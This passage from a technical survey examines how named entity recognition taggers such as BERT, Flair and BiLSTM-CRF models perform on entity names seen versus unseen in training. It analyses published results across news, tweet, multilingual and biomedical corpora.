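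Moving from CoNLL-2003 to OntoNotes barely lowers the scores on exact matches, which stay above 93. In the cross-corpus test by Augenstein and colleagues, by contrast, taggers missed more than half of the seen names. Conflicting labels probably explain much of the difference, because that test counted a name as seen even if it had a different type in training.

On WNUT-17, however, exact matches score only 52 to 57 with every input. They make up only about 7% of roughly a thousand test mentions, but their low scores suggest that having a name in the training data is not enough when the text around it is very different.

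### Context from the language model and from the tagger

A BiLSTM-CRF with ELMo can use surrounding words in two places. ELMo's vectors already depend on them, and the tagger's own recurrent layer combines information from across the sentence. To find out which matters more, Taillé and colleagues removed each in turn. Using ELMo[0] instead of ELMo takes away the language model's context. To take away the tagger's, they replaced its recurrent layer with a simple linear map that handles each word separately. (The CRF still considers neighbouring tags.)

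These are the F1 scores on new mentions, always after training on CoNLL-2003:

| Source of context | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | WNUT-17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.6 | 56.8 | 32.4 |
| Tagger's recurrent layer | 83.5 | 66.1 | 32.6 |
| Language model | 80.1 | 69.5 | 37.5 |
| Both | 85.8 | 72.4 | 36.5 |

On CoNLL-2003, the recurrent layer alone adds 14.9 points and the language model alone adds 11.5. Together they add 17.2, far less than the sum, so they must supply much of the same information. The language model's context adds only 2.3 points to a tagger that already has a recurrent layer.

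ELMo matters more on unfamiliar text. On OntoNotes, it adds 6.3 points on top of the recurrent layer. On WNUT-17, the recurrent layer barely helps by itself and slightly hurts performance when combined with ELMo. Taillé and colleagues explain that the recurrent layer learned about context from a small set of news articles, while ELMo learned from a much larger and more general corpus.

Both kinds of context help new mentions much more than known ones. On CoNLL-2003, adding both raises F1 by 3.7 points on exact matches, from 92.2 to 95.9, and by 17.2 points on new mentions. This is fairly good evidence that the taggers were not just looking names up. But "context" here includes the other words in the same name. A tagger without either source has to label "Harrow" with no direct information about the next word, "Bank". Some of the gain may therefore come from inside the names rather than from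 the surrounding sentences.

### Five taggers in English, Spanish and Dutch

Tu and Lignos compared five complete taggers, training each one five times. CharLSTM and CharCNN are recurrent taggers that use different small networks to process letters. The others were Flair, the base version of BERT (this time fine-tuned), and BERT-CRF, which adds a CRF layer. For Spanish and Dutch, they used BERT models pretrained on those languages.

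The weighted-average formula gives the seen recall and the gap:

| Corpus | Tagger | Overall | Unseen | Seen (derived) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | CharLSTM | 86.38 | 72.71 | 92.3 | 19.6 |
| | CharCNN | 86.28 | 72.50 | 92.3 | 19.8 |
| | Flair | 89.42 | 77.56 | 94.6 | 17.0 |
| | BERT | 89.84 | 79.97 | 94.1 | 14.2 |
| | BERT-CRF | 89.32 | 78.46 | 94.0 | 15.6 |
| ReCoNLL | CharLSTM | 91.90 | 86.94 | 96.4 | 9.5 |
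| | CharCNN | 91.93 | 87.06 | 96.4 | 9.3 |
| | Flair | 93.66 | 89.93 | 97.0 | 7.1 |
| | BERT | 92.36 | 87.94 | 96.4 | 8.4 |
| | BERT-CRF | 92.29 | 87.55 | 96.6 | 9.0 |
| Spanish | CharLSTM | 79.76 | 70.56 | 85.8 | 15.2 |
| | CharCNN | 77.05 | 67.28 | 83.5 | 16.2 |
| | Flair | 87.47 | 79.89 | 92.4 | 12.5 |
| | BERT | 88.85 | 83.04 | 92.7 | 9.6 |
| | BERT-CRF | 88.70 | 82.36 | 92.9 | 10.5 |
| Dutch | CharLSTM | 77.35 | 66.32 | 90.6 | 24.3 |
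| | CharCNN | 74.55 | 64.50 | 86.6 | 22.1 |
| | Flair | 89.43 | 82.86 | 97.3 | 14.5 |
| | BERT | 91.68 | 86.65 | 97.7 | 11.1 |
| | BERT-CRF | 91.26 | 85.88 | 97.7 | 11.9 |

Flair and BERT have smaller gaps than the two older recurrent taggers in every corpus. On OntoNotes, BERT's overall recall is 3.46 points higher than CharLSTM's, and the gain splits as follows:

Unseen mentions: 0.303 × (79.97 − 72.71) = 2.20 points

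Seen mentions: 0.697 × (94.13 − 92.32) = 1.26 points

The 30% of mentions that are unseen account for 64% of the improvement. In a test set of 11,265 mentions, the improvement amounts to about 250 more unseen names and 140 more seen ones.

BERT missed 27% fewer unseen mentions than CharLSTM and 24% fewer seen ones, so it improved on both by almost the same proportion. Unseen mentions made up most of the reduction mainly because they were about 61% of the mentions that CharLSTM missed. On ReCoNLL, the overall gain was only 0.46 points, and all of it came from unseen mentions.

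Whether BERT or Flair is better depends on the corpus. On ReCoNLL, Flair has higher recall on both seen and unseen mentions. On OntoNotes, BERT's recall is 2.4 points higher on unseen mentions, while Flair's is about half a point higher on seen ones. BERT's precision on OntoNotes is lower, at 87.52 against 88.56. These figures imply that BERT found roughly 50 more mentions than Flair but produced about 140 more false positives. Part of its lead on unseen mentions may therefore come from marking more spans as names, which does not lower recall.

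The largest differences are in Spanish and Dutch, where BERT's unseen recall is 12 and 20 points above CharLSTM's. Tu and Lignos suggest that researchers have put less work into optimising the older taggers for these two languages. They did no tuning beyond choosing when to stop training, and they used Flair's Dutch settings for Spanish. Better-tuned versions of the older taggers might come closer to BERT.

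### Known names with another type

Results on the unseen-type mentions, which are known names with a new type, are very different. Tu and Lignos leave out the OntoNotes scores for this group because it makes up less than 1% of the mentions. The missing scores can be calculated from recall on all unseen mentions, recall on unseen-tokens mentions, and the group's size of about 105 mentions. The same calculation almost exactly reproduces BERT's published scores on ReCoNLL and Spanish.

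| Tagger | ReCoNLL (85 mentions) | OntoNotes (about 105, derived) | Spanish (64 mentions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharLSTM | 75.29 | about 21 | 46.25 |
| CharCNN | 74.41 | about 22 | 49.38 |
| Flair | 78.53 | about 31 | 42.81 |
| BERT | 85.29 | about 43 | 51.25 |
| BERT-CRF | 82.12 | about 42 | 49.38 |

Names labelled with a different type in training seem to be much harder to recognise than names that were never labelled. On OntoNotes, BERT found 81% of the names that never appeared as mentions in training, but only about 43% of those that had appeared with a different type. In Spanish, the figures were 85% and 51%.

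ReCoNLL is the exception. BERT's recall there is 34 points higher than in Spanish, too large a difference to attribute to chance, even with such small groups. The kinds of names may explain the difference. About 71 of the 85 English mentions are organisations, whereas the Spanish ones are divided among locations, organisations, people and miscellaneous names. Many of the English organisations are probably sports teams named after cities. *CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) classified the 231 articles in the original CoNLL-2003 test set and found that 101 were about sport, mostly lists of results or fixtures. A list like "Chelsea 2 Everton 2" makes it easy to tell that a place name refers to a team.

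BERT is ahead of Flair in all three corpora, but this lead is much less certain because it is about five mentions in Spanish and just as small on ReCoNLL.

### Names with several types in the test set

Type-confusable mentions test whether a tagger can give the same string different labels in different sentences. They make up 6.3% of mentions in ReCoNLL, 7.7% in OntoNotes, 10.7% in Spanish and only 0.2% in Dutch, where there are too few to measure. (One passage by Tu and Lignos has the English and Spanish percentages the wrong way round.) The recall scores are:

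| Tagger | ReCoNLL (about 356 mentions) | OntoNotes (about 867) | Spanish (about 381) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharLSTM | 85.52 | 80.65 | 70.31 |
| CharCNN | 85.58 | 79.80 | 68.48 |
| Flair | 88.47 | 86.00 | 77.02 |
| BERT | 88.28 | 84.72 | 80.00 |
| BERT-CRF | 87.02 | 85.46 | 79.74 |

Tu and Lignos conclude that Flair handles these mentions better than BERT in English. On ReCoNLL its lead is less than one mention, so the claim depends on OntoNotes, where the lead is about 11. Flair has a CRF layer, which plain BERT lacks. Adding one to BERT closes more than half of the gap on OntoNotes, so the language model may not be the main reason for Flair's lead. On ReCoNLL, though, adding the CRF layer lowered BERT's score.

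Most type-confusable mentions have a surface form that occurs in training, and these are much harder than other seen mentions. BERT's recall on OntoNotes is 94.1 for all seen mentions but 85.61 for the seen type-confusable ones. Some errors on known names therefore come from choosing wrongly between familiar types.

Correct answers in this group don't always require understanding the sentence. Rueda and colleagues point out that fixtures in CoNLL-2003 often have the form "ANAHEIM AT BUFFALO", and that in 41 test examples the annotators labelled the second team as a location. The training set follows the same convention, so a tagger can be scored as correct on "BUFFALO" by learning the layout, even though the label is arguably wrong.

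### Old training data and recent news

All these test sets are old, and developers have used the CoNLL-2003 one for two decades. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built a new one from Reuters articles published on 5–7 December 2020, following the original annotation style. They trained more than 20 models on the 1996 training data and tested them on both sets. These are some of the F1 scores:

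| Tagger | 1996 test set | 2020 test set |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's CRF tagger | 88.28 | 76.58 |
| BiLSTM-CRF with GloVe | 91.00 | 72.57 |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF with GloVe | 90.25 | 84.37 |
| ELMo | 92.36 | 87.08 |
| Flair | 92.46 | 87.31 |
| BERT base | 91.38 | 87.73 |
| BERT large | 91.77 | 89.93 |
| RoBERTa base | 92.08 | 93.13 |
| LUKE | 94.25 | 95.29 |

RoBERTa is a BERT-style model pretrained on more text, including recent news, and LUKE adds representations of entities to RoBERTa. Neither model scored lower on the new articles from 2020. The older recurrent taggers lost between 6 and 18 points, although they were only one or two points behind RoBERTa on the original 1996 test set. Across all the models, each extra point on the 1996 set was associated with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 set.

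Liu and Ritter also checked whether developers had overfitted to the old test set. They randomly redivided the 1996 articles into new training, development and test sets, and nearly every model did better on the new test set than on the old one. That makes overfitting an unlikely explanation, though they tried only one new split.

The date of the pretraining text mattered more. Pretraining ELMo on news from 2016–2019 instead of 2007–2011 raised its F1 on the 2020 articles from 87.08 to 90.79 and barely changed its score on the 1996 articles. The more recent text contains more of the names in the 2020 news, but also more of its topics and wording. Ordinary F1 can't separate the effect of the names from that of the topics and wording, and the study does not compare seen and unseen names.

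Another of their experiments is more informative about how much models rely on memorised training names. RoBERTa base, trained on only 10% of the examples, scored 88.49 on the 2020 articles, higher than Flair trained on all the examples. That tenth contains far fewer names to remember, so RoBERTa must have relied heavily on other information, either from the sentences or from pretraining.

### Later measurements of fine-tuned models

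Researchers have since measured recall on new names in more specialised text. In *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, Kim and Kang divide unseen mentions into new names for concepts that occur in training (synonyms) and names for new concepts. They compared ordinary BERT with similar models pretrained on biomedical text, including BioBERT and PubMedBERT. For disease names in a corpus called BC5CDR, recall was:

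| Tagger | Seen | New synonym | New concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tagger | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BERT | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 |
| BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| PubMedBERT | 93.1 | 78.3 | 75.7 |

Biomedical pretraining added less than 2 points on seen names and 10 to 14 on the two groups of unseen names. With those two groups combined, the gap between seen and unseen names is about 28 points for BERT and 16 for PubMedBERT. The lookup tagger had lower overall precision than the language models but found more of the seen names than any of them, so neural taggers miss some names that appeared in their training data.

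Results for African languages show a similar problem. *MasakhaNER* (2021) reports that F1 on entities absent from the training set averaged 9.1 points below overall F1 for a recurrent tagger, and 5.4 points below for multilingual BERT (mBERT) and the similar model XLM-R. In *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022), which covers more languages, the drop was 9.3 points for a larger version of XLM-R and 7.6 for a version adapted to African languages.

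A more recent result shows that a large gap can remain after fine-tuning. On the Sanskrit benchmark *Padārtha*, MuRIL, a BERT-style model pretrained on Indian languages, recalled 80.6% of seen mentions and 24.0% of unseen ones using five broad entity types. This gap of nearly 57 points is only somewhat smaller than the CRF's 63, though the test set is weighted towards rare names.

Models can also score higher on unseen names. In *SciDMT* (2024), a corpus of dataset, method and task names from scientific papers, BERT and its scientific version, SciBERT, scored higher on the unseen subset than they did overall, although the corpus's developers had expected them to score lower.

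### Comparing gaps from different studies

The difference between two published gaps doesn't reliably measure progress on new names, because each gap also depends on recall on seen names. SENNA, from 2011, had a gap of 4.5 points on the CoNLL-2003 test set in the study by Augenstein and colleagues, and BERT's gap on ReCoNLL is 8.4 points. Their recall on unseen names was about the same, 87.3% for SENNA and 87.9% for BERT. BERT's gap is larger because its recall on seen names was 96.4%, against SENNA's 91.8%. Even these recalls aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies define and score unseen names differently.

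The set of entity types can change which corpus looks harder. From Tu and Lignos's figures, BERT's gap is 14.2 points on OntoNotes and 8.4 on ReCoNLL. With Taillé and colleagues' partial and new scores averaged, weighted by group size, the difference is about 11 F1 points on both OntoNotes and CoNLL-2003. One likely reason is that Taillé and colleagues reduced OntoNotes to four types, while Tu and Lignos kept all 18, including works of art and laws. The models also differed. One team used a frozen large BERT with a recurrent tagger, and the other fine-tuned the base version.

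Corrections to a test set can affect the groups too. According to Rueda and colleagues, ReCoNLL was built by looking for test mentions whose labels differed from those in training, then correcting 105 labels. Some corrections could turn an unseen-type mention into a seen one. Another corrected version, CoNLL++, changes 309 labels. It shares its name with Liu and Ritter's set of 2020 articles.

Many papers compare unseen names with all names instead of seen ones, so the difference they report depends on the share of names that are unseen. In *MasakhaNER*, mBERT's F1 was 7.9 points lower on unseen entities than on all entities in Hausa, and 6.6 points lower in Wolof. But 33% of the test entities were unseen in Hausa, compared with 70% in Wolof. If F1 behaved like recall and these percentages counted mentions, the gap between seen and unseen entities would be about 12 points in Hausa and 22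 in Wolof, so Wolof would have the larger gap despite its smaller drop.

*A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition (NER) in Conversational Music* (2023) counts a name as seen if it occurs in the training set or if BERT encountered it during pretraining. Its seen group would therefore include many names that other studies call unseen.

Comparisons are much safer within one study, where every tagger has the same training set and test mentions. So the differences between BERT and CharLSTM on OntoNotes, or between GloVe and ELMo in the same tagger, are better evidence of progress on new names than any difference between gaps published years apart.

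## Which unseen mentions are hard to recognise

Even within one study, the seen-unseen gap is measured between two sets of names that differ in more than novelty. In news text, the seen group includes many countries and large companies, while the unseen group includes many people. Unseen names also tend to be rarer, and they may be longer or harder to annotate. A tagger would probably have missed some of them even if they had been in the training set.

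### Giving both groups the same mix of types

In an invented example, a test set has 500 places and 500 titles of books and films. The places are easier to recognise, and more of them occur in training.

| Type | Seen: found / total | Seen recall | Unseen: found / total | Unseen recall | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 380 / 400 | 95% | 90 / 100 | 90% | 5 |
| Titles | 75 / 100 | 75% | 260 / 400 | 65% | 10 |
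| All | 455 / 500 | 91% | 350 / 500 | 70% | 21 |

The pooled gap is more than twice as large as the gap for either type, because most of the seen names are places and most of the unseen ones are titles. To remove this effect, one chooses a single weight w for each type t and uses it for both groups:

Adjusted gap = sum over types of w_t × (R_seen,t − R_unseen,t)

With equal weights, seen recall is 85% and unseen recall 77.5%, so the gap is 7.5 points. The other 13.5 points came from the mix of types. The gap depends somewhat on the weights, and is 6 points with the seen group's mix and 9 with the unseen group's.

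The same method works for length or any other property a program can count, but combining properties soon makes the groups too small. Four types and three lengths already make twelve pairs of groups.

Ambiguity makes the gap between seen and unseen names look smaller. It mostly affects seen names, because frequent names have more chances to appear with a second type. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais found that only 2.3% of distinct names in the OntoNotes training set have more than one type, but these names account for 25.2% of the mentions. Removing the type-confusable mentions from Tu and Lignos's OntoNotes results widens BERT's gap from 14.2 points to about 15.

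### The entity coverage ratio

Some seen names, like Newcastle the club in the earlier example, rarely had the right type in training. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Generalization of Neural Models*, used a finer measure, the entity coverage ratio. For a surface form e, it is

ρ(e) = sum over types k of (share of e's training mentions with type k) × (share of e's test mentions with type k)

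If e is never a mention in training, ρ is 0. In their example, "chelsea" is a person six times and an organisation four times in training, and a person three times and an organisation twice in the test set:

ρ = 0.6 × 3/5 + 0.4 × 2/5 = 0.52

This is the chance that a randomly chosen training mention of "chelsea" has the same type as a randomly chosen test mention. (The paper prints a divisor of 3 instead of 5, which would give 0.87.) The average combines a ratio of 0.6 for the person and 0.4 for the organisation. The paper's group descriptions refer to one type at a time, so it probably sorted the test mentions by these separate values.

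The table gives F1 for five groups, defined by how often the name had the correct type in training. All the taggers are recurrent networks with a CRF, and WNUT-16 is a corpus of tweets.

| Corpus and input | Always | More than half | Half or less | Only other types | Never a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, random vectors | 95.1 | 94.8 | 73.5 | 38.0 | 66.4 |
| CoNLL-2003, GloVe | 98.4 | 96.3 | 81.3 | 57.8 | 87.2 |
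| CoNLL-2003, BERT | 97.7 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 92.4 |
| CoNLL-2003, Flair + GloVe | 98.6 | 96.4 | 87.1 | 73.6 | 93.4 |
| WNUT-16, random vectors | 60.6 | 83.8 | 50.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| WNUT-16, GloVe | 89.3 | 92.6 | 45.7 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| WNUT-16, BERT | 77.8 | 81.6 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| WNUT-16, Flair + GloVe | 90.5 | 89.9 | 61.7 | 42.1 | 48.4 |

On CoNLL-2003, the three taggers with pretrained input did better on names that had never appeared as mentions in training than on names that had usually appeared there with a different type. A simple split into seen and unseen therefore counts some of the hardest names as seen. On the tweets, new names were much harder to recognise than almost everything else, and a conflicting label made them only a little harder.

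The group scores are probably too high. BERT's group scores on CoNLL-2003 average about 94 when weighted by approximate group size, but its overall F1 was 91.3, so the group scores seem to leave out some false positives. This matters more for comparisons with other studies than for comparisons between groups.

### Annotation errors and ReCoNLL

A low coverage ratio can also mean that an annotator made a mistake. If a name has one type throughout the training set and another in a single test sentence, the test label is worth checking. Fu and colleagues used the ratio to find such cases and corrected 65 test sentences and 14 training sentences by hand. The result is ReCoNLL, which Tu and Lignos later used.

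When they then retrained four taggers, F1 rose from 89.10 to 89.85 with GloVe, from 91.79 to 92.65 with ELMo, from 91.34 to 92.16 with BERT, and from 93.03 to 93.78 with Flair. These gains are large compared with the differences between leading taggers at the time, but small compared with the gap between seen and unseen mentions, which was still 8.4 points for BERT on ReCoNLL after the corrections.

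The search could also find errors only where a test label disagreed with the training labels. It would miss errors that annotators had made in both the training and test data, and any error on a name that did not appear in training. Such corrections tend to bring the test labels closer to the training labels, which helps taggers that rely on remembered names.

### Familiar wording around the name

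A name can be new while the words around it are familiar. To measure how familiar those words are, the same study collected 50 frequent two- and three-word patterns found near names of each type, turned them into BERT vectors, and calculated how similar the patterns were between corpora. It then trained a tagger on each of seven corpora, cut to equal size, and tested each tagger on all seven.

On the OntoNotes weblogs test set, training on CoNLL-2003 gave an F1 of 17.5 and training on OntoNotes magazines gave 21.8. CoNLL-2003 covered the names better, with an average coverage ratio of 0.37 against 0.15 for the magazines, but the wording in the magazines was far more similar to that of the weblogs.

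Fu and colleagues report that both measures correlate closely with F1, mostly above 0.9 for a given test corpus. These correlations include the cases where a tagger was trained and tested on the same corpus, which score far higher on both measures and on F1. Across the other 42 pairs of training and test corpora, the correlations calculated from their table are about 0.62 for names and 0.43 for wording. The tagger had no pretrained vectors or information about spelling, so it depended on familiar words more than later models do.

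### Which attributes predict errors

In *Interpretable Multi-dataset Evaluation for Named Entity Recognition*, also from 2020, Fu and colleagues compared eight attributes of names and sentences. They sorted the test mentions into buckets by one attribute at a time and calculated F1 for each bucket, using twelve taggers and six corpora. Two statistics summarise the result: the rank correlation between the attribute and F1, and the standard deviation of F1 across buckets. These are the averages for a tagger that uses Flair and GloVe:

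| Attribute | Rank correlation with F1 | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the name in training | 0.91 | 13.1 |
| Label consistency of the name | 0.87 | 11.6 |
| Label consistency of its words | 0.67 | 8.7 |
| Length of the name | −0.92 | 6.5 |
| Share of new words in the sentence | −0.11 | 5.8 |
| Frequency of its words in training | 0.24 | 5.3 |
| Share of names in the sentence | −0.16 | 5.2 |
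| Length of the sentence | 0.08 | 4.0 |

The standard deviation is more useful than the rank correlation because, with only about four buckets, even a small but steady trend gives a rank correlation close to 1.

The study concludes that label consistency and name length have the most consistent influence across corpora, and that frequency is a minor factor. That is true of the frequency of single words, but the frequency of the whole name has the largest standard deviation in the table. This is partly because a name that never occurs as a mention in training has, by definition, a frequency and a label consistency of zero, so both attributes largely measure novelty again. Length doesn't depend on the training set, and its standard deviation is about half as large.

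The method also doesn't separate the attributes from each other. If long names are more often new, some of the apparent effect of length could be due to novelty, and the reverse is equally possible. Sorting mentions by both attributes at once would show how much each contributes, but the study doesn't do this.

BERT did worst on names with low label consistency or low frequency. Fu and colleagues reasoned that more context might help, so they joined neighbouring sentences and trained and tested on the longer passages. On OntoNotes weblogs, F1 rose from 66.35 to 76.42. Names with low label consistency gained the most. The longest names gained little, and in three of the five corpora with connected text they did worse. Tweets didn't benefit, probably because neighbouring tweets in the corpus are unrelated. Part of the difficulty with inconsistent names therefore came from testing taggers on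 isolated sentences.

### New words and familiar words in new roles

As in CoNLL-2003, many new names in OntoNotes consist entirely of familiar words. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais counted 3,597 unseen mentions in the test set but only 1,745 unseen tokens inside names, so at least half of the unseen mentions contain no new word. In those mentions, the difficulty for the tagger is recognising that familiar words form a name.

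HardEval measures this with its "diff" tokens, words whose label in the test sentence differs from their usual one. The table gives the share of tokens that each of two systems labelled wrongly. Illinois is a tagger with hand-built features, and BERT here means BERT-large.

| Corpus and tagger | New word in a name | Usually outside names, here inside | Usually another type | Usually in a name, here outside |
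|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, Illinois | 12% | 41% | 29% | 42% |
| CoNLL-2003, BERT | 9% | 29% | 18% | 50% |
| OntoNotes, Illinois | 29% | 46% | 36% | 40% |
| OntoNotes, BERT | 13% | 21% | 18% | 37% |

Familiar words in an unusual role (diff tokens) were harder than new words for both taggers on both corpora. On CoNLL-2003, diff tokens make up 2.4% of test tokens but 34% of BERT's errors. On OntoNotes, they make up 4.9% of tokens and 56% of errors, while unseen tokens account for only 9% of errors.

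Inconsistent annotation causes some of these errors. In the CoNLL-2003 training set, "EASTERN" occurs 16 times, always in the heading "EASTERN DIVISION", which annotators labelled miscellaneous. In the test set, they labelled all four instances of "EASTERN CONFERENCE" as ordinary text, so a tagger that generalises sensibly from the training headings is marked wrong on all four.

### New names for known diseases, and new diseases

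In *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, Kim and Kang evaluated one entity type at a time, so the biomedical corpora they used make a better test of novelty. When every mention is a disease, the difference between people and places can't affect the gap between seen and unseen mentions.

The split into synonyms and new concepts relies on links that annotators made from each mention to a medical database. Motrin, for example, is a new synonym if the training set mentions the drug only as ibuprofen. Kim and Kang call seen mentions memorisable. The table adds two more sets of mentions and two more taggers to the earlier results for BC5CDR diseases, with recall in the order memorisable, synonym and concept:

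| Tagger | NCBI diseases | BC5CDR diseases | BC5CDR chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of mentions | 515 / 191 / 81 | 2,642 / 960 / 642 | 3,438 / 456 / 1,453 |
| PubMedBERT | 94.5 / 81.1 / 77.7 | 93.1 / 78.3 / 75.7 | 98.3 / 85.5 / 88.2 |
| BlueBERT | 95.9 / 80.4 / 76.7 | 93.2 / 76.9 / 72.7 | 98.0 / 81.6 / 86.0 |
| BioBERT | 95.5 / 80.9 / 84.1 | 93.3 / 74.9 / 73.7 | 97.8 / 82.1 / 87.0 |
| BERT | 95.0 / 79.0 / 70.7 | 91.5 / 64.0 / 63.4 | 97.0 / 72.4 / 81.1 |
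| Lookup tagger | 88.8 / 0 / 0 | 96.7 / 0 / 0 | 96.2 / 0 / 0 |
| Lookup with database synonyms | 88.5 / 13.8 / 0 | 96.0 / 32.9 / 0 | 95.9 / 32.7 / 1.4 |

With synonyms and concepts combined, the gap ranges from 11 points for PubMedBERT on chemicals to 28 for BERT on diseases in BC5CDR. So a difference in entity types can't be the only reason taggers find fewer new names.

New concepts weren't consistently harder to recognise than new synonyms. They were slightly harder among the BC5CDR diseases and easier among the chemicals. (One sentence in the paper reverses these results.) The lack of a consistent difference makes sense because a tagger learns from marked spans, without concept identifiers. To the tagger, Motrin is just a new string unless it learned during pretraining that Motrin and ibuprofen are related.

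Adding database synonyms to the lookup tagger recovered at most a third of the new synonyms. Authors evidently write many disease and drug names in forms that the databases don't list.

The NCBI results for new concepts need some caution because they rest on 81 mentions. BioBERT's 13-point lead over BERT on these concepts amounts to 11 mentions. About a third of the 81 are abbreviations, of which BioBERT found 89.6% and BERT 65.2%, a difference of about six mentions.

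### COVID-19

Kim and Kang tested a really new name by collecting 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19" from abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They counted any prediction that included the name as correct. BioBERT found 45.7% of the occurrences after training on NCBI diseases and 3.4% after training on BC5CDR diseases. By contrast, its overall recall on the two ordinary test sets was 90.5% and 86.3%, respectively.

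The spelling of "COVID-19" caused most of the difficulty. When the researchers changed it to "COVID" in the same sentences, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%. In another experiment, they replaced ten abbreviations in the training data with invented ones such as "IST-5", and recall on "COVID-19" rose to 56.6% for the model trained on NCBI and 27.6% for the one trained on BC5CDR.

One training name seems to explain much of the difference between the corpora. NCBI contains a disease called "EA-2", which has the same pattern of capitals, hyphen and number as "COVID-19". After the researchers shortened it to "EA", BioBERT's recall on "COVID-19" fell from 45.7% to 11.2%. BC5CDR has no disease with this pattern, but it has chemicals such as "MK-486", which may have taught the model that such strings are not diseases. Training on MedMentions, a corpus with several times as many disease mentions, still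 gave a recall of only 12.7%.

Unseen names vary widely in how hard they are to recognise. A new disease called "something syndrome" is easy for a tagger because it has strong name regularity, but the same tagger may miss nearly all mentions of a disease whose name looks like a product code. Average recall on unseen names is therefore a poor guide to recall on either kind of name.

### Reducing the bias towards training labels

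Kim and Kang also read 100 of BioBERT's errors on new disease names in BC5CDR. They attributed 36 to the model relying on a single word's usual label in training. For example, "encephalopathy" is always the first word of a name in training, so the model left "acute" out of "acute encephalopathy". It also missed "epithelial defects" because "epithelial" is always outside names in training, even though "defects" is usually inside one.

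Their remedy changes how the model learns. For each word, a program calculates b_k, the share of its training occurrences that have label k. During training, these shares are multiplied by the model's own probabilities p_k:

combined probability of k = p_k × b_k / (sum over all labels j of p_j × b_j)

The training loss depends on the combined probability. If "encephalopathy" always has the label B, then b_B is 1 and the combined probability of B is 1 whatever the model predicts. The loss on that word is then zero, so the model learns nothing from its label and has to learn from less predictable words. At test time the model uses only its own probabilities.

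The effects, in points, were:

| Corpus and model | Memorisable | Synonym | Concept | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI diseases, BioBERT | −1.3 | +0.6 | +2.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| NCBI diseases, BERT | −1.9 | +1.0 | +2.5 | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| BC5CDR diseases, BioBERT | −0.9 | +2.2 | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| BC5CDR diseases, BERT | −1.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| BC5CDR chemicals, BioBERT | −0.7 | +0.7 | +1.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
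| BC5CDR chemicals, BERT | −0.4 | +1.3 | +2.8 | −2.5 | −0.9 |

In every case, recall on new names rose but F1 fell. For BioBERT on NCBI, the gap between recall on known and new names narrowed by about 2.3 points, but more than half of that came from finding fewer known names. The method is therefore worth using only where finding new names matters much more than avoiding false alarms.

It helped more with some unusual names. Recall on "precocious puberty" rose from 71.1% to 90.0%, and on "VACTERL association" from 31.0% to 43.8%. It did little for "COVID-19", where recall rose only to 47.3%. These tests measured recall alone, so they don't show how many extra false positives the model produced.

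The bias towards training labels had helped BioBERT as well as harmed it. Among 100 names that the original model found and the debiased version missed, 23 had abnormal predictions. Fifteen of these predictions, such as "Loss of", weren't noun phrases, and five left out a regular part of the name, such as "syndrome".

### Concept splits in recent work

Researchers have continued to separate known from new concepts, but mostly in tasks that require the system to identify the concept. *BELB* (2023), a benchmark for biomedical entity linking, supplies ready-made lists of new concepts and of known concepts under new names. More recent results show very large gaps:

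- *MA-COIR* (2025) tested a model that names the concepts expressed in a passage, and its recall on unseen concepts was close to zero in two corpora.
- *SynCABEL* (2026) linked 83.0% of mentions of seen concepts correctly in SPACCC, a Spanish clinical corpus, and 30.2% of mentions of unseen ones, even after synthetic training examples had added 9.4 points to the second figure.
- In one corpus used for *LongBEL*, moving from a 1-billion-parameter baseline to an 8-billion-parameter one raised recall on seen concepts from 88.7% to 92.1%, while recall on unseen concepts went from 57.5% to 50.2%, though with margins of 5 to 6 points.

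These gaps are wider than Kim and Kang's because the tasks are harder. A tagger can mark an unfamiliar disease without knowing which disease it is, but a linking system has to choose the right database entry. *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026) states that there is little clear experimental evidence on recognising unseen concepts, and proposes giving partial credit for predicting a closely related concept.

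The choice of statistic can also change which corpus seems to test new concepts. Leaman and colleagues found a Jaccard overlap of 19.6% between the concepts in the NCBI training and test sets, and concluded that the corpus is a substantial test of generalisation to new concepts. But Kim and Kang found that only 10.3% of its test mentions refer to a new concept. Jaccard overlap can be low for concepts, as for names, even when most test mentions are familiar.

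### How much of the gap the controls explain

Conflicting labels make names very hard to recognise, but they explain little of the overall gap because unseen-type mentions are rare. If BERT had found all 85 in ReCoNLL, its gap would have fallen only from 8.4 points to about 8.0. On OntoNotes, finding all of the roughly 105 would have reduced the gap from 14.2 points to about 12.4.

The mix of types could explain more of the gap in news text, where people dominate the unseen group, but calculating how much requires seen and unseen recall for each type. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 11 to 28 points remain in biomedical corpora with only one type. The effect of length is less certain, since none of these studies compares seen and unseen names of the same type and length.

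The difference that remains after such controls has at least two possible causes. The tagger has no stored label for the name, and the name may also look unlike the names it learned from. Sorting existing mentions into seen and unseen groups can't fully separate these causes, because the two groups always contain different names in different sentences. The "COVID" test avoided that problem by changing the name and keeping the sentence.

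## Experiments that change the name or hide the context

As the example of tagger A illustrated, recall on seen and unseen names doesn't show whether a tagger used the name or the sentence around it.

*Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* uses a distinction that David McDonald drew in 1993. Internal evidence comes from the name itself, and external evidence comes from the words around it. Either can be strong or weak, which gives four combinations:

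| | Context points to one type | Context fits several types |
|---|---|---|
| Name points to one type | Anna Berg abdicated the throne. | We talked about Anna Berg. |
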